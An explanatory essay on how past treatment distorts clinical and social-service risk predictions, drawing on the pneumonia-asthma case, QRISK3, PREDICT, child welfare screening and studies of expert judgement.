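# Using outcome predictions shaped by past treatment as aids to expert judgement

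## What is a prognostic estimate, and how does past treatment get into it?

A prognostic model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a person's probability of a future outcome from their present characteristics. Doctors use such models to estimate the chance of a heart attack, a recurrence of cancer or a death in hospital, and child welfare agencies, courts and schools use similar models. Most of these models are trained on records of people who were already receiving some kind of care. A low estimate of risk could therefore mean that similar people were never in much danger, or that they were in danger and treatment protected them. Anyone deciding how to treat the next person needs to know which explanation is correct.

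The standard example is a mid-1990s University of Pittsburgh project to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. Home treatment was cheaper and typically more comfortable for patients with mild pneumonia (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). The researchers took the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, built eight models on 9,847 of them, each using a different method, and kept the other 4,352 for testing. The models used up to 46 facts about each patient from around the time of admission, such as age, breathing rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma, to predict who would survive. About 11% of the test patients died, but for seven of the eight models, there were no more than two deaths among the tenth of test patients predicted to be safest,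 about 435 people.

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules that a person could read. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalled that this method produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. When the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, they said the pattern was probably real, even though they considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Hospitals probably admitted such patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care. People with asthma probably also watch their breathing more closely and seek help sooner. Early arrival and aggressive care had together pushed these patients' death rate below that of other patients.

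That explanation is the researchers' inference. None of the 46 variables recorded what treatment a patient went on to receive, so nobody could confirm it from the data that the models used. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) presented it as fact, with asthma patients usually going directly to intensive care, but Caruana later used "probably" at nearly every step of his account. The uncertainty has some practical importance. A patient who arrives early and is then sent home keeps the benefit of arriving early but loses the benefit of intensive care, so how badly the low estimate would have misled a doctor depends on which of the two did more to lower the estimate.

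The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided against using it on patients. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network surely had too. The team knew several ways to repair that fault, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that nobody could inspect the network for others like it. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team instead chose logistic regression, which adds up a visible weight for each characteristic. It had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but a person could find that weight and change it. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues ran a newer kind of readable model on the same records. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest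 pain, which the original project had missed. They suspected that these new patterns had the same cause.

### What the number measures

Suppose that of 100 patients with both asthma and pneumonia, 20 would die if all stayed at home and 5 would die if all went to intensive care (these figures are invented). If intensive care is the treatment under consideration, the patients' *untreated risk* is 20% and their *treated risk* is 5%. "Untreated" means only that they go without intensive care; they would still take antibiotics at home. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the two risks, here 15 percentage points.

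Now suppose that doctors in the past sent 90 of every 100 such patients to intensive care and the other 10 home, and that the two groups were equally ill. This pattern of decisions is the *historical treatment policy*: the way people in the training data actually received treatment. Under it, 4.5 of the 90 die on average and 2 of the 10, which makes 6.5%. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, call a figure of this sort the *risk under current care*, meaning the probability of the outcome if treatment continues as it was in the training data. A model that ignores treatment estimates exactly this. It would place the asthma patients well below the 11% average of the Pittsburgh records, although one in five of them would die at home. (How the gap between the two risks depends on the old policy is the subject of the next section.)

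Ideally, a doctor choosing a treatment would see both the treated and the untreated risk, but sometimes one is enough. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that a low untreated risk can make treatment unnecessary however well it works, and that a very poor outlook even with treatment may be a reason not to treat. The risk under current care can't substitute for either risk unless almost everyone or almost no one in the records had the treatment.

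Researchers usually judge a prognostic model by two other properties. *Discrimination* is how well it ranks people. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that someone who has the outcome gets a higher score than someone who does not. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guesswork. In a follow-up to the pneumonia project, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) measured 0.863 for their best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. Given one patient who did badly and one who did not, the network therefore ranks the pair correctly about 86 times in 100, and logistic regression about 77 times. This gap probably overstates how much discrimination one loses by choosing a model one can read, since the same logistic regression method scored 0.829 with half as many training cases and,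 oddly, got worse with more. On the larger set of 14,199 patients, Caruana and colleagues put the network's lead at only about 0.02.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 6.5% each and 13 of them die, it is well calibrated for that group. The invented asthma estimate is perfectly calibrated as long as doctors keep sending nine in ten of these patients to intensive care.

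### Accurate about the past, wrong for the decision

Both properties depend on how predictions compare with outcomes, and treatment affects those outcomes. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024) explain in *From algorithms to action* that an ordinary outcome model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming doctors keep making decisions as they always have. But doctors consult the model to change some of those decisions. More data or a better algorithm would only give a better estimate of that same chance.

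Their own example runs in the opposite direction from asthma. A hypothetical model predicts survival in advanced lung cancer from how fast the tumour is growing. It correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but it does not estimate how radiotherapy would affect them. A clinician sees the poor outlook, concludes that the patient will not live long enough to benefit from palliative radiotherapy, and withholds it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped most.

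The Pittsburgh researchers' database held only patients who had been admitted to hospital, so Cooper and colleagues (1997) stated that their work depended on the assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal remedy would have been a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but they rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would have been assigned to home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, who built the rule learner's models, renamed the two predictions from "outpatient therapy" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk" because the models could learn only about inpatient deaths from the records (*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, 1995).

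Adding outpatients to the data narrows the gap but does not close it. The 2005 study had 2,287 patients, some of whom doctors had treated at home. At one plausible cut-off, the neural network's predictions would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of the 394 (1.3%) died or had another dire outcome, such as a severe complication. But doctors had sent home only 280 of the 686, so at least 114 of the 394 were treated in hospital. We therefore can't assume that the rate would still have been 1.3% if all 394 had stayed at home. Cooper and colleagues described the analysis as preliminary and dependent on assumptions that needed further study.

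An estimate can also reflect treatment that people in the original data started after the point of prediction. QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to offer statins, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people began during those ten years, a problem called *treatment drop-in*. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that a person may score low because similar people started treatment later, so a low score is poor evidence that the person can do without treatment.

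Switching a model's treatment variable on and off does not necessarily show the effect of the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues tried this with PREDICT, a cardiovascular model from New Zealand that includes the use of blood pressure medication among its predictors. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 15%. If the entry is changed to "no medication", the predicted risk falls to 11%. This does not mean that stopping the medication would lower her risk. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which itself raises the risk but is not included in the model. This is *confounding by indication*, in which the reasons for giving a treatment also affect the outcome.

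The models can still predict well despite this. *Prognosis and prognostic research*, a primer on the subject, notes that "not every predictor is a cause", and a prognostic model may use any characteristic that helps. Caruana observed that an insurer setting premiums would want to keep the asthma pattern, because patients with asthma did die less often under the care they got. The same pattern becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care. In *Prognosis in medicine* (1987), Hilden and Habbema had made the general point that prognosis "cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action", and they counted medical intervention among its parts. On this view, a stated risk of death is incomplete unless it specifies the treatment.

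### A rule or an aid

How much harm an incomplete statement does depends on how directly the estimate determines treatment. In some systems the estimate is used by rule, with no further judgement before treatment is assigned. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes the simplest form, in which patient *i* has a predicted risk *R<sub>i</sub>* and a threshold *C<sub>i</sub>*, and receives the intervention exactly when *R<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *C<sub>i</sub>*. Any error that moves the estimate across the threshold changes the patient's treatment. If a hospital admitted only patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more, it would send home all 100 of the invented asthma patients, whose predicted risk is 6.5%, and 20 would die instead of the six or seven who died before.

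The Pittsburgh group instead intended the estimate for an expert who makes the decision and may overrule it. Ambrosino and colleagues imagined a physician who was unsure about home treatment and consulted the model, ideally with a calculation simple enough to do on paper. Cooper and colleagues in 1997 treated the prediction as one factor among several, alongside the patient's likely time to recovery, wishes and circumstances at home. They added that high accuracy was probably necessary, but not sufficient, for such an aid to do any good.

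In practice, one score can serve both as an aid to judgement and as a rule for choosing treatment. From the same 14,199 patients, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia*, derived a points score now known as the Pneumonia Severity Index, which they said "may help physicians". MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* presents it as a table that assigns outpatient treatment to scores up to 90 and admission to higher scores. The footnotes leave part of the decision to the clinician. According to them, many clinicians admit any patient with low blood oxygen whatever the score, and admission or extra support is worth considering for patients who are frail or isolated.

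It is disputed whether an expert in that position makes a distorted estimate safe to use. The *complement argument* is that a biased prediction can still improve decisions because the expert adds knowledge the model lacks. A doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma can discount the low figure for that patient and still benefit from how the model weighs age, blood tests and breathing rate.

According to the *unseen-error argument*, an expert cannot correct a prediction when nothing shows where or how much past treatment has distorted it. A doctor who notices that the predicted risk for a patient with asthma is too low may see no reason to question an equally low prediction for a patient with a history of chest pain.

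## How far off can the estimate be, and in which direction?

If a treatment works, the risk under current care is lower than the untreated risk, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the gap. Take a group of people who look alike to the model because they have the same values for every characteristic it uses. A share *p* of them had the treatment. Let *a* be the risk these treated people would have faced without it, *b* their risk with it, and *c* the risk of the people who went without. Then:

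- untreated risk of the whole group = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*
- risk under current care = *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*

The people who went without treatment add the same amount to both lines, so the difference between the lines is *p*(*a* − *b*). Since *a* − *b* is the average effect of the treatment among those who had it:

*risk under current care = untreated risk − (share treated × average effect among those treated)*

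This holds however doctors chose whom to treat. No record contains *a*, because nobody sees what would have happened to the treated patients without the treatment, so researchers have to estimate it. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes 93 patients who had proton radiotherapy. A model built on 750 earlier patients, all of whom had the older photon therapy, predicted that 47% of the 93 would have had the outcome under photons. The actual figure under protons was 25%, so the average effect among those treated was 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 31). If half of a group of such patients had protons, a model that ignored the type of radiotherapy would put their risk 11 points below their risk under photons.

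### When the ranking reverses

The next example is a more dangerous version of the asthma one, again with invented numbers. We assume that the treated and untreated patients within each group are otherwise alike, so the effect of treatment is the same among those treated as for the whole group.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated risk | 30% | 12% |
| Treated risk | 5% | 8% |
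| Treatment effect | 25 points | 4 points |
| Share treated | 90% | 20% |
| Share treated × effect | 22.5 points | 0.8 points |
| Risk under current care | 7.5% | 11.2% |

Without treatment, patients with asthma are two and a half times as likely to die as the others, but the model ranks them as the safer group. A hospital that used this ranking to decide whom to send home would discharge patients with asthma first, even though they most need to stay.

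The ranking reverses because doctors treated the asthma patients more often than the other group. If they had treated 20% of both groups, the asthma patients' risk under current care would be 25%, and the ranking would be correct. With the other group's figures unchanged, the order flips once doctors treat more than about 75% of the asthma patients. Better targeting by doctors therefore makes the ranking worse, because the model's risk estimates for patients in danger are lower when doctors have reliably identified and helped such patients.

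Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on which risk the reader takes it for. The 7.5% figure is far below the asthma patients' untreated risk. It is somewhat above their treated risk because it includes the deaths of the 10% who went without intensive care. If the treatment were harmful, the estimate would instead be too high for untreated risk and too low for treated risk.

### Three ways to handle treatment

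In practice the treated and untreated patients are rarely alike. Suppose the asthma group's untreated risk is still 30% and 90% of the group are still treated, but doctors sent home only the mildest tenth, 3% of whom died. Of the other 90%, 8% died in intensive care and 33% would have died at home. The whole group's risk under current care is still 7.5%. But because of this extreme confounding by indication, the recorded death rate is now higher among patients who had intensive care (8%) than among those who did not (3%).

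Van Geloven and colleagues found problems with all three of the usual options for a developer with these records. Entering treatment as a predictor gives an estimated risk of 8% for "intensive care" and 3% for "home". Restricting the data to untreated patients also gives 3%, and ignoring treatment gives 7.5%. All of these are far below the true untreated risk, and the two options that seem to correct for treatment do worse than ignoring it.

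PREDICT, which includes treatment as a predictor, showed the same pattern in real data. Switching off the entry for blood pressure medication lowered a woman's predicted risk to 11%. In *Making predictions under interventions*, Lin, Poppe and colleagues (2024) compared the effect of such a switch with trial results. They refitted the model to 453,451 people and looked at those with high blood pressure who took no medication for it. Switching the medication entry on raised their predicted risk by 41% on average. When they also lowered the blood pressure entry to 130, as if the medication had worked, the risk still rose by 12%. According to the trial evidence they used, the medication actually reduces risk by 27%.

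Lin and colleagues also tried reweighting the records to make the treated and untreated people comparable. This gave a 16% increase, with an interval wide enough to include a sizeable reduction, and they concluded that some confounding almost certainly remained. The simple switch worked tolerably well for other changes. Changing "smoker" to "ex-smoker" cut the predicted risk by 37%, against 27% in the published evidence. They needed outside evidence to learn which entries could be trusted, because the model doesn't show this.

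Even without confounding, a model can hide part of a treatment's effect if it also includes consequences of the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 17 million British adults that associated smoking with a lower risk of death from Covid-19. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so its estimate for smoking left out some of the harm smoking does through that disease. The analysts had warned against interpreting the result causally, but France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies.

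A model can give a wrong estimate even when it has the right treatment effect built in, if it also uses measurements that the treatment has changed. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who starts medication with a systolic blood pressure of 140 and returns with 130. The model subtracts the full benefit of the medication, then subtracts part of it again because the blood pressure is lower, so the second estimate is too low.

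Users can make the same mistake with any entry they can change. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) report anecdotal evidence that people enter a lower body mass index into QRISK to see how losing weight would affect a patient, and suspect the practice is widespread.

A developer who wants to estimate patients' risk if treated may use data only from treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues point to a review of 58 observational studies of models for patients on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had gone on the machine, yet 11 had the stated main aim of informing decisions about whether to start it. Doctors had chosen these patients, perhaps for reasons the models did not include, so the estimates may not hold for the wider group about whom a doctor is still deciding.

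Restricting the data to untreated people can also make the estimate too low. If PREDICT's developers had used only people who took no blood pressure medication, van Geloven and colleagues expect that the model would again have estimated the woman's risk at about 11%, because it would have learned from relatively healthy people. But where doctors withhold a treatment from patients they consider too frail for it, the untreated are the sicker group, and a model built on their data will overestimate everyone else's untreated risk. The approach is sound when treatment was assigned at random, as in a trial with a placebo arm.

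Ignoring later treatment yields the risk under current care, and the identity gives the error in that estimate. QRISK3 combines this approach with restriction, since its developers ignored later statin use and excluded people who were already taking statins. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a patient's risk if they do not start treatment now but may start later from their risk if they never start, which is the risk a doctor deciding about statins needs.

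Ignoring treatment also distorts the weights a model gives to individual characteristics. If doctors prescribe medication to people with high blood pressure, those people have fewer heart attacks than they otherwise would, and the model underestimates how much high blood pressure matters. The estimate is then most wrong for the patients doctors have been most careful to treat.

### How large the errors are

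Simulations can measure the error directly because the researcher sets the true untreated risk. In *Explicit inclusion of treatment in prognostic modelling was recommended*, Groenwold, Moons and colleagues (2016) simulated 1,000 sets of 1,000 patients for each scenario. Two characteristics affected both the outcome and the chance of treatment. About half the patients were treated, and treatment halved the odds of the outcome. The correct decision was to treat anyone whose untreated risk exceeded 10%. In each cell below, the first figure is the rate at which decisions based on the model wrongly withheld treatment, and the second is the rate at which they wrongly gave it.

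| Handling of treatment | Both characteristics recorded | One unrecorded | One unrecorded, and it is the stronger predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 24.9% / 0.1% | 35.1% / 17.2% | 37.7% / 32.8% |
| Untreated people only | 12.4% / 2.9% | 50.0% / 11.9% | 84.3% / 6.3% |
| Entered as a predictor | 6.3% / 3.7% | 40.9% / 14.3% | 73.1% / 9.5% |

When the records contained everything that had influenced the doctors, adding treatment as a predictor prevented most of the cases in which treatment was wrongly withheld. When the records lacked one of the two characteristics, treatment was wrongly withheld more often, and wrongly given less often, with both remedies than with a model that left treatment out. Some of the wrongly withheld treatment resulted from having one fewer predictor. In simulated trials, where treatment was assigned at random, using the model that included treatment but lacked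 one characteristic led to treatment being wrongly withheld at a rate of 22.0%. Confounding raised that rate to 40.9%.

Groenwold and colleagues recommend modelling treatment explicitly, but acknowledge that the choice is less clear when a confounder is missing. The missing-confounder columns are probably more realistic for a working doctor, since records seldom include everything a colleague saw at the bedside.

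The usual measures of quality barely differed between the models. With both characteristics recorded, the AUC was 0.789 for the model that ignored treatment and 0.799 for the one that included it, and in both the average predicted risk matched the observed rate exactly. Yet the model that ignored treatment wrongly withheld it about four times as often as the other. It made this error much less often when the treatment was weaker, at a rate of 8.8% when treatment cut the odds by only a tenth, down from 24.9%.

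In a 2018 study, Sperrin and colleagues simulated treatment drop-in, with half the patients on treatment at each of two time points. With a treatment threshold of 40%, a model that accounted for the whole course of treatment would have led to treatment for 29.2% of patients, compared with 2.9% for a model that ignored treatment. A model built on people who were untreated at the outset, as QRISK3 was, would have led to treatment for 14.9%, so excluding people already on treatment corrected only about half of the error.

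The errors look much smaller in real records of statin use. Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, followed 1,678,727 people in England who had neither cardiovascular disease nor statins at the start. About 14% began statins during follow-up. One model ignored this, and another assumed, from trial results, that statins cut risk by 25%. The average ten-year risk for men aged 65 was 17.3% in the first model and 18.5% in the second. For women of that age, it was 9.9% and 10.4%. Switching models moved few people across the 10% threshold at which British guidelines recommend statins.

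The identity explains why the gap was so small. If every 65-year-old man had taken statins for the full ten years, a 25% cut would have lowered his risk by about 4.6 percentage points. Many never took them and others started partway through, so the average reduction was only 1.2 points. This result depends on the assumed 25%. As Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia noted, Xu and colleagues used the same figure to adjust the outcomes they tested the model against, so the test could not reveal an error in that figure.

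The 2018 study found a larger difference in similar British records of almost three million people. The model that left out later statin use put 22.6% of patients above the 10% threshold, compared with 26.2% for the adjusted model. Statins alone can hardly explain this difference, because only 5.7% of the patients started them and the adjusted model estimated that the drugs lowered the odds of disease by only about 10%. The adjusted model also corrected for patients who left the database, which may explain some of the difference.

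Statins have a modest effect and only a minority of people started them, so they are close to a best case for ignoring treatment. Intensive care is a harder case. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 prognostic models for Covid-19 from the first months of the pandemic. For 21 of them, the developers recommended using the model to decide whether to start treatment, although their analysis did not estimate the risk needed for that decision. Twelve of those 21 papers did not mention later treatment.

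Prosepe and colleagues then used Dutch records of 22,251 hospital patients to estimate the risk of death within 28 days for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions. They estimated 40% when they ignored intensive care and 39% if he never went to intensive care, though the second figure should have been higher than the first. They blamed unmeasured confounding, since the records lacked breathing rate and blood oxygen, which both influence doctors' decisions to move a patient to intensive care. The real gap could therefore be much larger than the gap between these estimates, and its size can't be determined from these records.

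Two further estimates for the same man were 33% for dying before any move to intensive care and 46% for either dying or moving there. These estimates are for different outcomes, so the gap between them is not all error, but a doctor who mistakes one figure for another will misjudge the risk. For example, counting intensive care as a bad outcome makes patients under 70 appear to be at higher risk than the other methods do, because doctors often admit them to intensive care and they often survive.

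### Families and housing

Child welfare agencies face the same problem when they investigate a family or provide services. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, studied more than 30,000 calls to the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide whether to open an investigation, which is the treatment here. The outcome was another referral to the hotline within six months. The researchers trained one model on all the calls, ignoring the decision, and another only on calls that did not lead to an investigation.

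The first model rated more cases high-risk among the families whom workers had screened out than among those they had investigated, helped with services or separated from a child. The second model's scores rose with each step in the severity of the response, as one would expect if the workers were competent. The researchers also checked the scores against a different outcome, whether an investigation ended with the child placed outside the home. The first model's AUC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the second's was 0.62. If the county had used the first model to choose which half of calls to investigate, it would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in placement, compared with 27% using the second.

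Placement is an imperfect check, since it reflects what social workers decided as well as how much danger a child was in. But the standard test, which compares predictions with what happened, favoured the first model and made the second appear to overestimate risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) describes the same effect in medicine, where a model that is well calibrated for untreated patients can seem to overestimate risk when treatment has improved the outcomes. Coston and colleagues give a classroom example. Suppose a model perfectly predicts who will fail an exam without a tutor, only boys can attend the tutoring, and every tutored student passes. The model will seem to raise false alarms about boys, though the boys it flagged would have failed without tutoring.

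The second child welfare model uses data only from untreated cases, the approach that fails for PREDICT. This approach can work in Allegheny County only if the records, which hold more than 1,000 items per call, include nearly everything that influenced both the workers' decisions and the families' outcomes. Coston and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable but acknowledge that nobody can test it.

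In *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders*, Edmonds, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that records in homelessness services often omit information that affects who gets housed. Housing authorities score people with a standard survey, but caseworkers also act on what they learn in conversation and never write down. If they house the people who seem least able to cope, those left unhoused will be more resilient than the people with the same survey answers who were housed. A risk score learned from those who stayed unhoused will therefore be too low for the people caseworkers used to put first. Edmonds and colleagues tested their proposed correction on partly simulated data from a public repository, not on housing records, so their study doesn't estimate the size of this error among homeless people.

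## Why might a biased estimate still help an expert?

Housing caseworkers learn things in conversation that can make a score built from the records misleading, but this knowledge is also a reason to leave the decision with them, since it may let them use a flawed score well. The complement argument extends this idea to experts in general and has four premises. First, a model draws on far more cases than any one expert has seen. Second, the expert knows things about the person that are missing from the model's data. Third, people with a high predicted risk under current care tend to do badly despite the usual treatment, so they may need more. Fourth, if a trial has shown that a further treatment works on average, an expert can reasonably offer it to these people without knowing exactly how much each will benefit.

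If all this is right, the estimate can help even if it doesn't equal anyone's untreated risk, as long as it improves on what the expert would have thought without it.

There is good evidence that pooling cases helps. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, point out that researchers have known since at least 1954 that even very simple formulas often predict better than experts. Experts may still have something to add. Suppose an outcome depends on a blood test and on how ill the patient looks. A formula that uses the blood test precisely may predict better than a doctor who considers both only roughly. But the doctor has information that the formula lacks, so combining the formula with the doctor's judgement could work better than either alone.

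### Do experts add information?

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for whether an expert has information missing from people's recorded characteristics. They pair people whose recorded characteristics are identical, so any model using those characteristics must give both people the same estimate. They then swap the expert's two decisions in a random selection of pairs, repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled decisions match the outcomes as well as the real ones.

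If the expert used only the recorded characteristics, plus some guesswork, it should not matter which decision goes with which member of a pair. The hypothesis being tested is *Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*, where *X* is the recorded characteristics, *Ŷ* is the expert's decision and *Y* is the outcome. It means that for people with the same *X*, the decision carries no information about the outcome. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the shuffled ones, the researchers reject this hypothesis and conclude that the expert used something not in the records.

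The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard aid, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine characteristics, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to return within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes.

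| Who was admitted | Share of all patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients who were sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

As predictions, the doctors' decisions were less accurate than either rule, partly because doctors would much rather admit someone unnecessarily than send home a patient who is about to bleed heavily. But the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs to the score, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44. In 42 of those, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the adverse outcome and sent the other home. None of the 1,000 shuffled versions did as well. One possible explanation is that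 doctors ask patients about blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score.

The size of the benefit from this extra information is less clear. In their 2024 study, Alur and colleagues sorted patients from the same hospital data into seven groups whose members a class of simple models could not usefully tell apart. In 724 patients held back for testing, adding the doctors' decisions reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

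The doctors seemed to contribute mainly in a few kinds of patient. A policy that consulted the doctor about only one of the seven groups, and automated the other 86% of decisions, would have unnecessarily admitted 54% of the patients who had no adverse outcome, compared with 77% for the doctors. However, it would have caught only 97.4% of adverse outcomes, which is below the guideline minimum of 99%.

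X-ray diagnosis shows a similar pattern. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms on 500 chest X-rays, some of which showed a collapsed lung. Neither side was clearly better overall, but all eight algorithms reported a collapse in 148 patients, nearly 30%, and some of these reports were wrong. The radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who did not have a collapsed lung, although they also missed between 7% and 27% of those who did. The study took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of what the three added may be a way of reading X-rays that radiologists share.

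In these studies, the experts' judgements served as predictions. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to college advisors, whose job is to change the outcome. Georgia State University had randomly assigned 1,037 new students to either ordinary advising or a new programme. In the programme, specially trained advisors regularly reviewed students' plans and received an algorithm's warnings about students at academic risk. The programme improved grades and raised the six-year graduation rate by 7%.

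The programme's advisors recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave at each meeting, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers studied 424 of the students and 3,507 meetings, pairing students with similar background records to test whether the help each student received was associated with later grades or re-enrolment. Five of the 20 kinds of help were associated with at least one of these outcomes. Those five made up 5,615 of the 8,385 times advisors gave help, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisors' actions were plausibly based on things the algorithm could not have known.

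Two-thirds is probably too high. It includes every instance of each kind of help that passed, including schedule recommendations, which advisors gave to most students by default. Students who ask for a schedule are also likely already planning to come back.

Three of the five kinds of help were associated with worse grades, most likely because advisors gave this help to students they knew to be in difficulty. The advisors' notes support this explanation, describing missed appointments, unpaid fees and a student with no permanent home. Still, the numbers alone can't rule out the possibility that the help did harm. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of this kind can never settle this question by themselves, because exactly the same data can arise whether or not advisors target their help expertly.

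### Why passing the test is not enough

These studies reasonably support the premise that experts have information that the model lacks. That premise is not enough to support the complement argument, because the error comes from past treatment. An expert can know a lot about how a patient will fare without knowing anything about how treatment has distorted the estimate.

In the bleeding study, a doctor who asks about blood thinners learns a fact about the current patient and can use it to adjust the estimate, which will probably improve the prediction on average. But if the estimate is also too low because earlier doctors gave similar patients especially close attention, the patient's answer won't reveal this. The doctor would need to know how the people in the training data were treated, which the next section discusses.

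The test can also fail to detect an expert who has exactly the right knowledge. For example, suppose 100 patients have identical records, but fifty have a 30% risk of death at home and a 5% risk in hospital, while the other fifty have a 5% risk at home. A doctor recognises the sicker fifty and admits them. On average, 5% of each group then die, so the doctor's decisions are uncorrelated with deaths and the test detects no expertise. If hospital care had not reduced the risk, 30% of the admitted patients would have died on average, and the test would easily have detected the same expertise.

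Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that change the outcome. They argue that this matters less in their study because the emergency doctor decides only whether to admit the patient, and a specialist usually decides later whether the patient needs an urgent procedure. They could also see which patients sent home had to come back. This defence seems fair for the bleeding study, but it would not work for the pneumonia records, because intensive care probably did change which of those patients died.

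### People who do badly despite treatment

The other half of the complement argument is about what to do with a high estimate. It came up in a dispute in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that began when a 2025 feature article argued that psychiatry needs models of how treatment would affect each patient, and that models which only predict outcomes "may be futile at best and actively harmful at worse". *Precision psychiatry*, a commentary on the article (Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel, 2025), called this conclusion overstated and misleading.

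They agree that a predicted probability can't show which treatment to choose, but they claim it can identify people at high risk of a poor outcome, who would therefore benefit from additional help. The clinician can then recommend something known to reduce risk on average. They accept that a model that doesn't account for later treatment estimates risk under current care, and that it will apply only in places with similar practices. In their view, this makes it suitable for finding people who remain at high risk under standard treatment.

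Seyedsalehi and colleagues give the example of OxMIV (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence), a tool that estimates the probability that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Researchers have validated it in British early intervention services for psychosis. Seyedsalehi and colleagues suggest that clinicians could use a high score as a reason to assess the patient further or to offer more support, such as treatment for substance misuse, more frequent visits and medication reviews, psychological therapy, or help with unstable housing. The clinician has to work out which of these the patient needs, because the score does not show it.

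The psychiatrists who wrote the original article objected in April 2026 that this sorts patients by risk without personalising their treatment. Much of the advice that follows a high score, such as to exercise more or eat better, would also suit a patient with a low score, so the prediction changes how urgently the clinician acts but not what they do. The psychiatrists also raised the asthma problem. If high-risk psychiatric patients in the records had received crisis support or lithium, a model might rate similar new patients as low-risk, and a clinician might then withhold the treatment that had protected the earlier ones.

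The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Seyedsalehi and colleagues concede that choosing between treatments requires causal methods, and that nobody should read a model's weights as the effects of changing a patient's characteristics. The reply concedes that full causal models are hard to build from routine psychiatric data, and that ordinary risk models can help with triage, provided that clinicians use them transparently and nobody presents them as a guide to individual treatment. The commentary proposed something similar for OxMIV. When clinicians' time is scarce, a change in urgency can matter a great deal because it determines who gets seen first.

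Both sides therefore accept that a high score can be a reason to do more. Van Geloven and colleagues also object to this step, arguing that "more than current care" is not a defined treatment and that its benefit is unknown. Current care is a mixture in which some people had a great deal of treatment and others very little, so an expert cannot tell from a high score what a particular patient would get more of.

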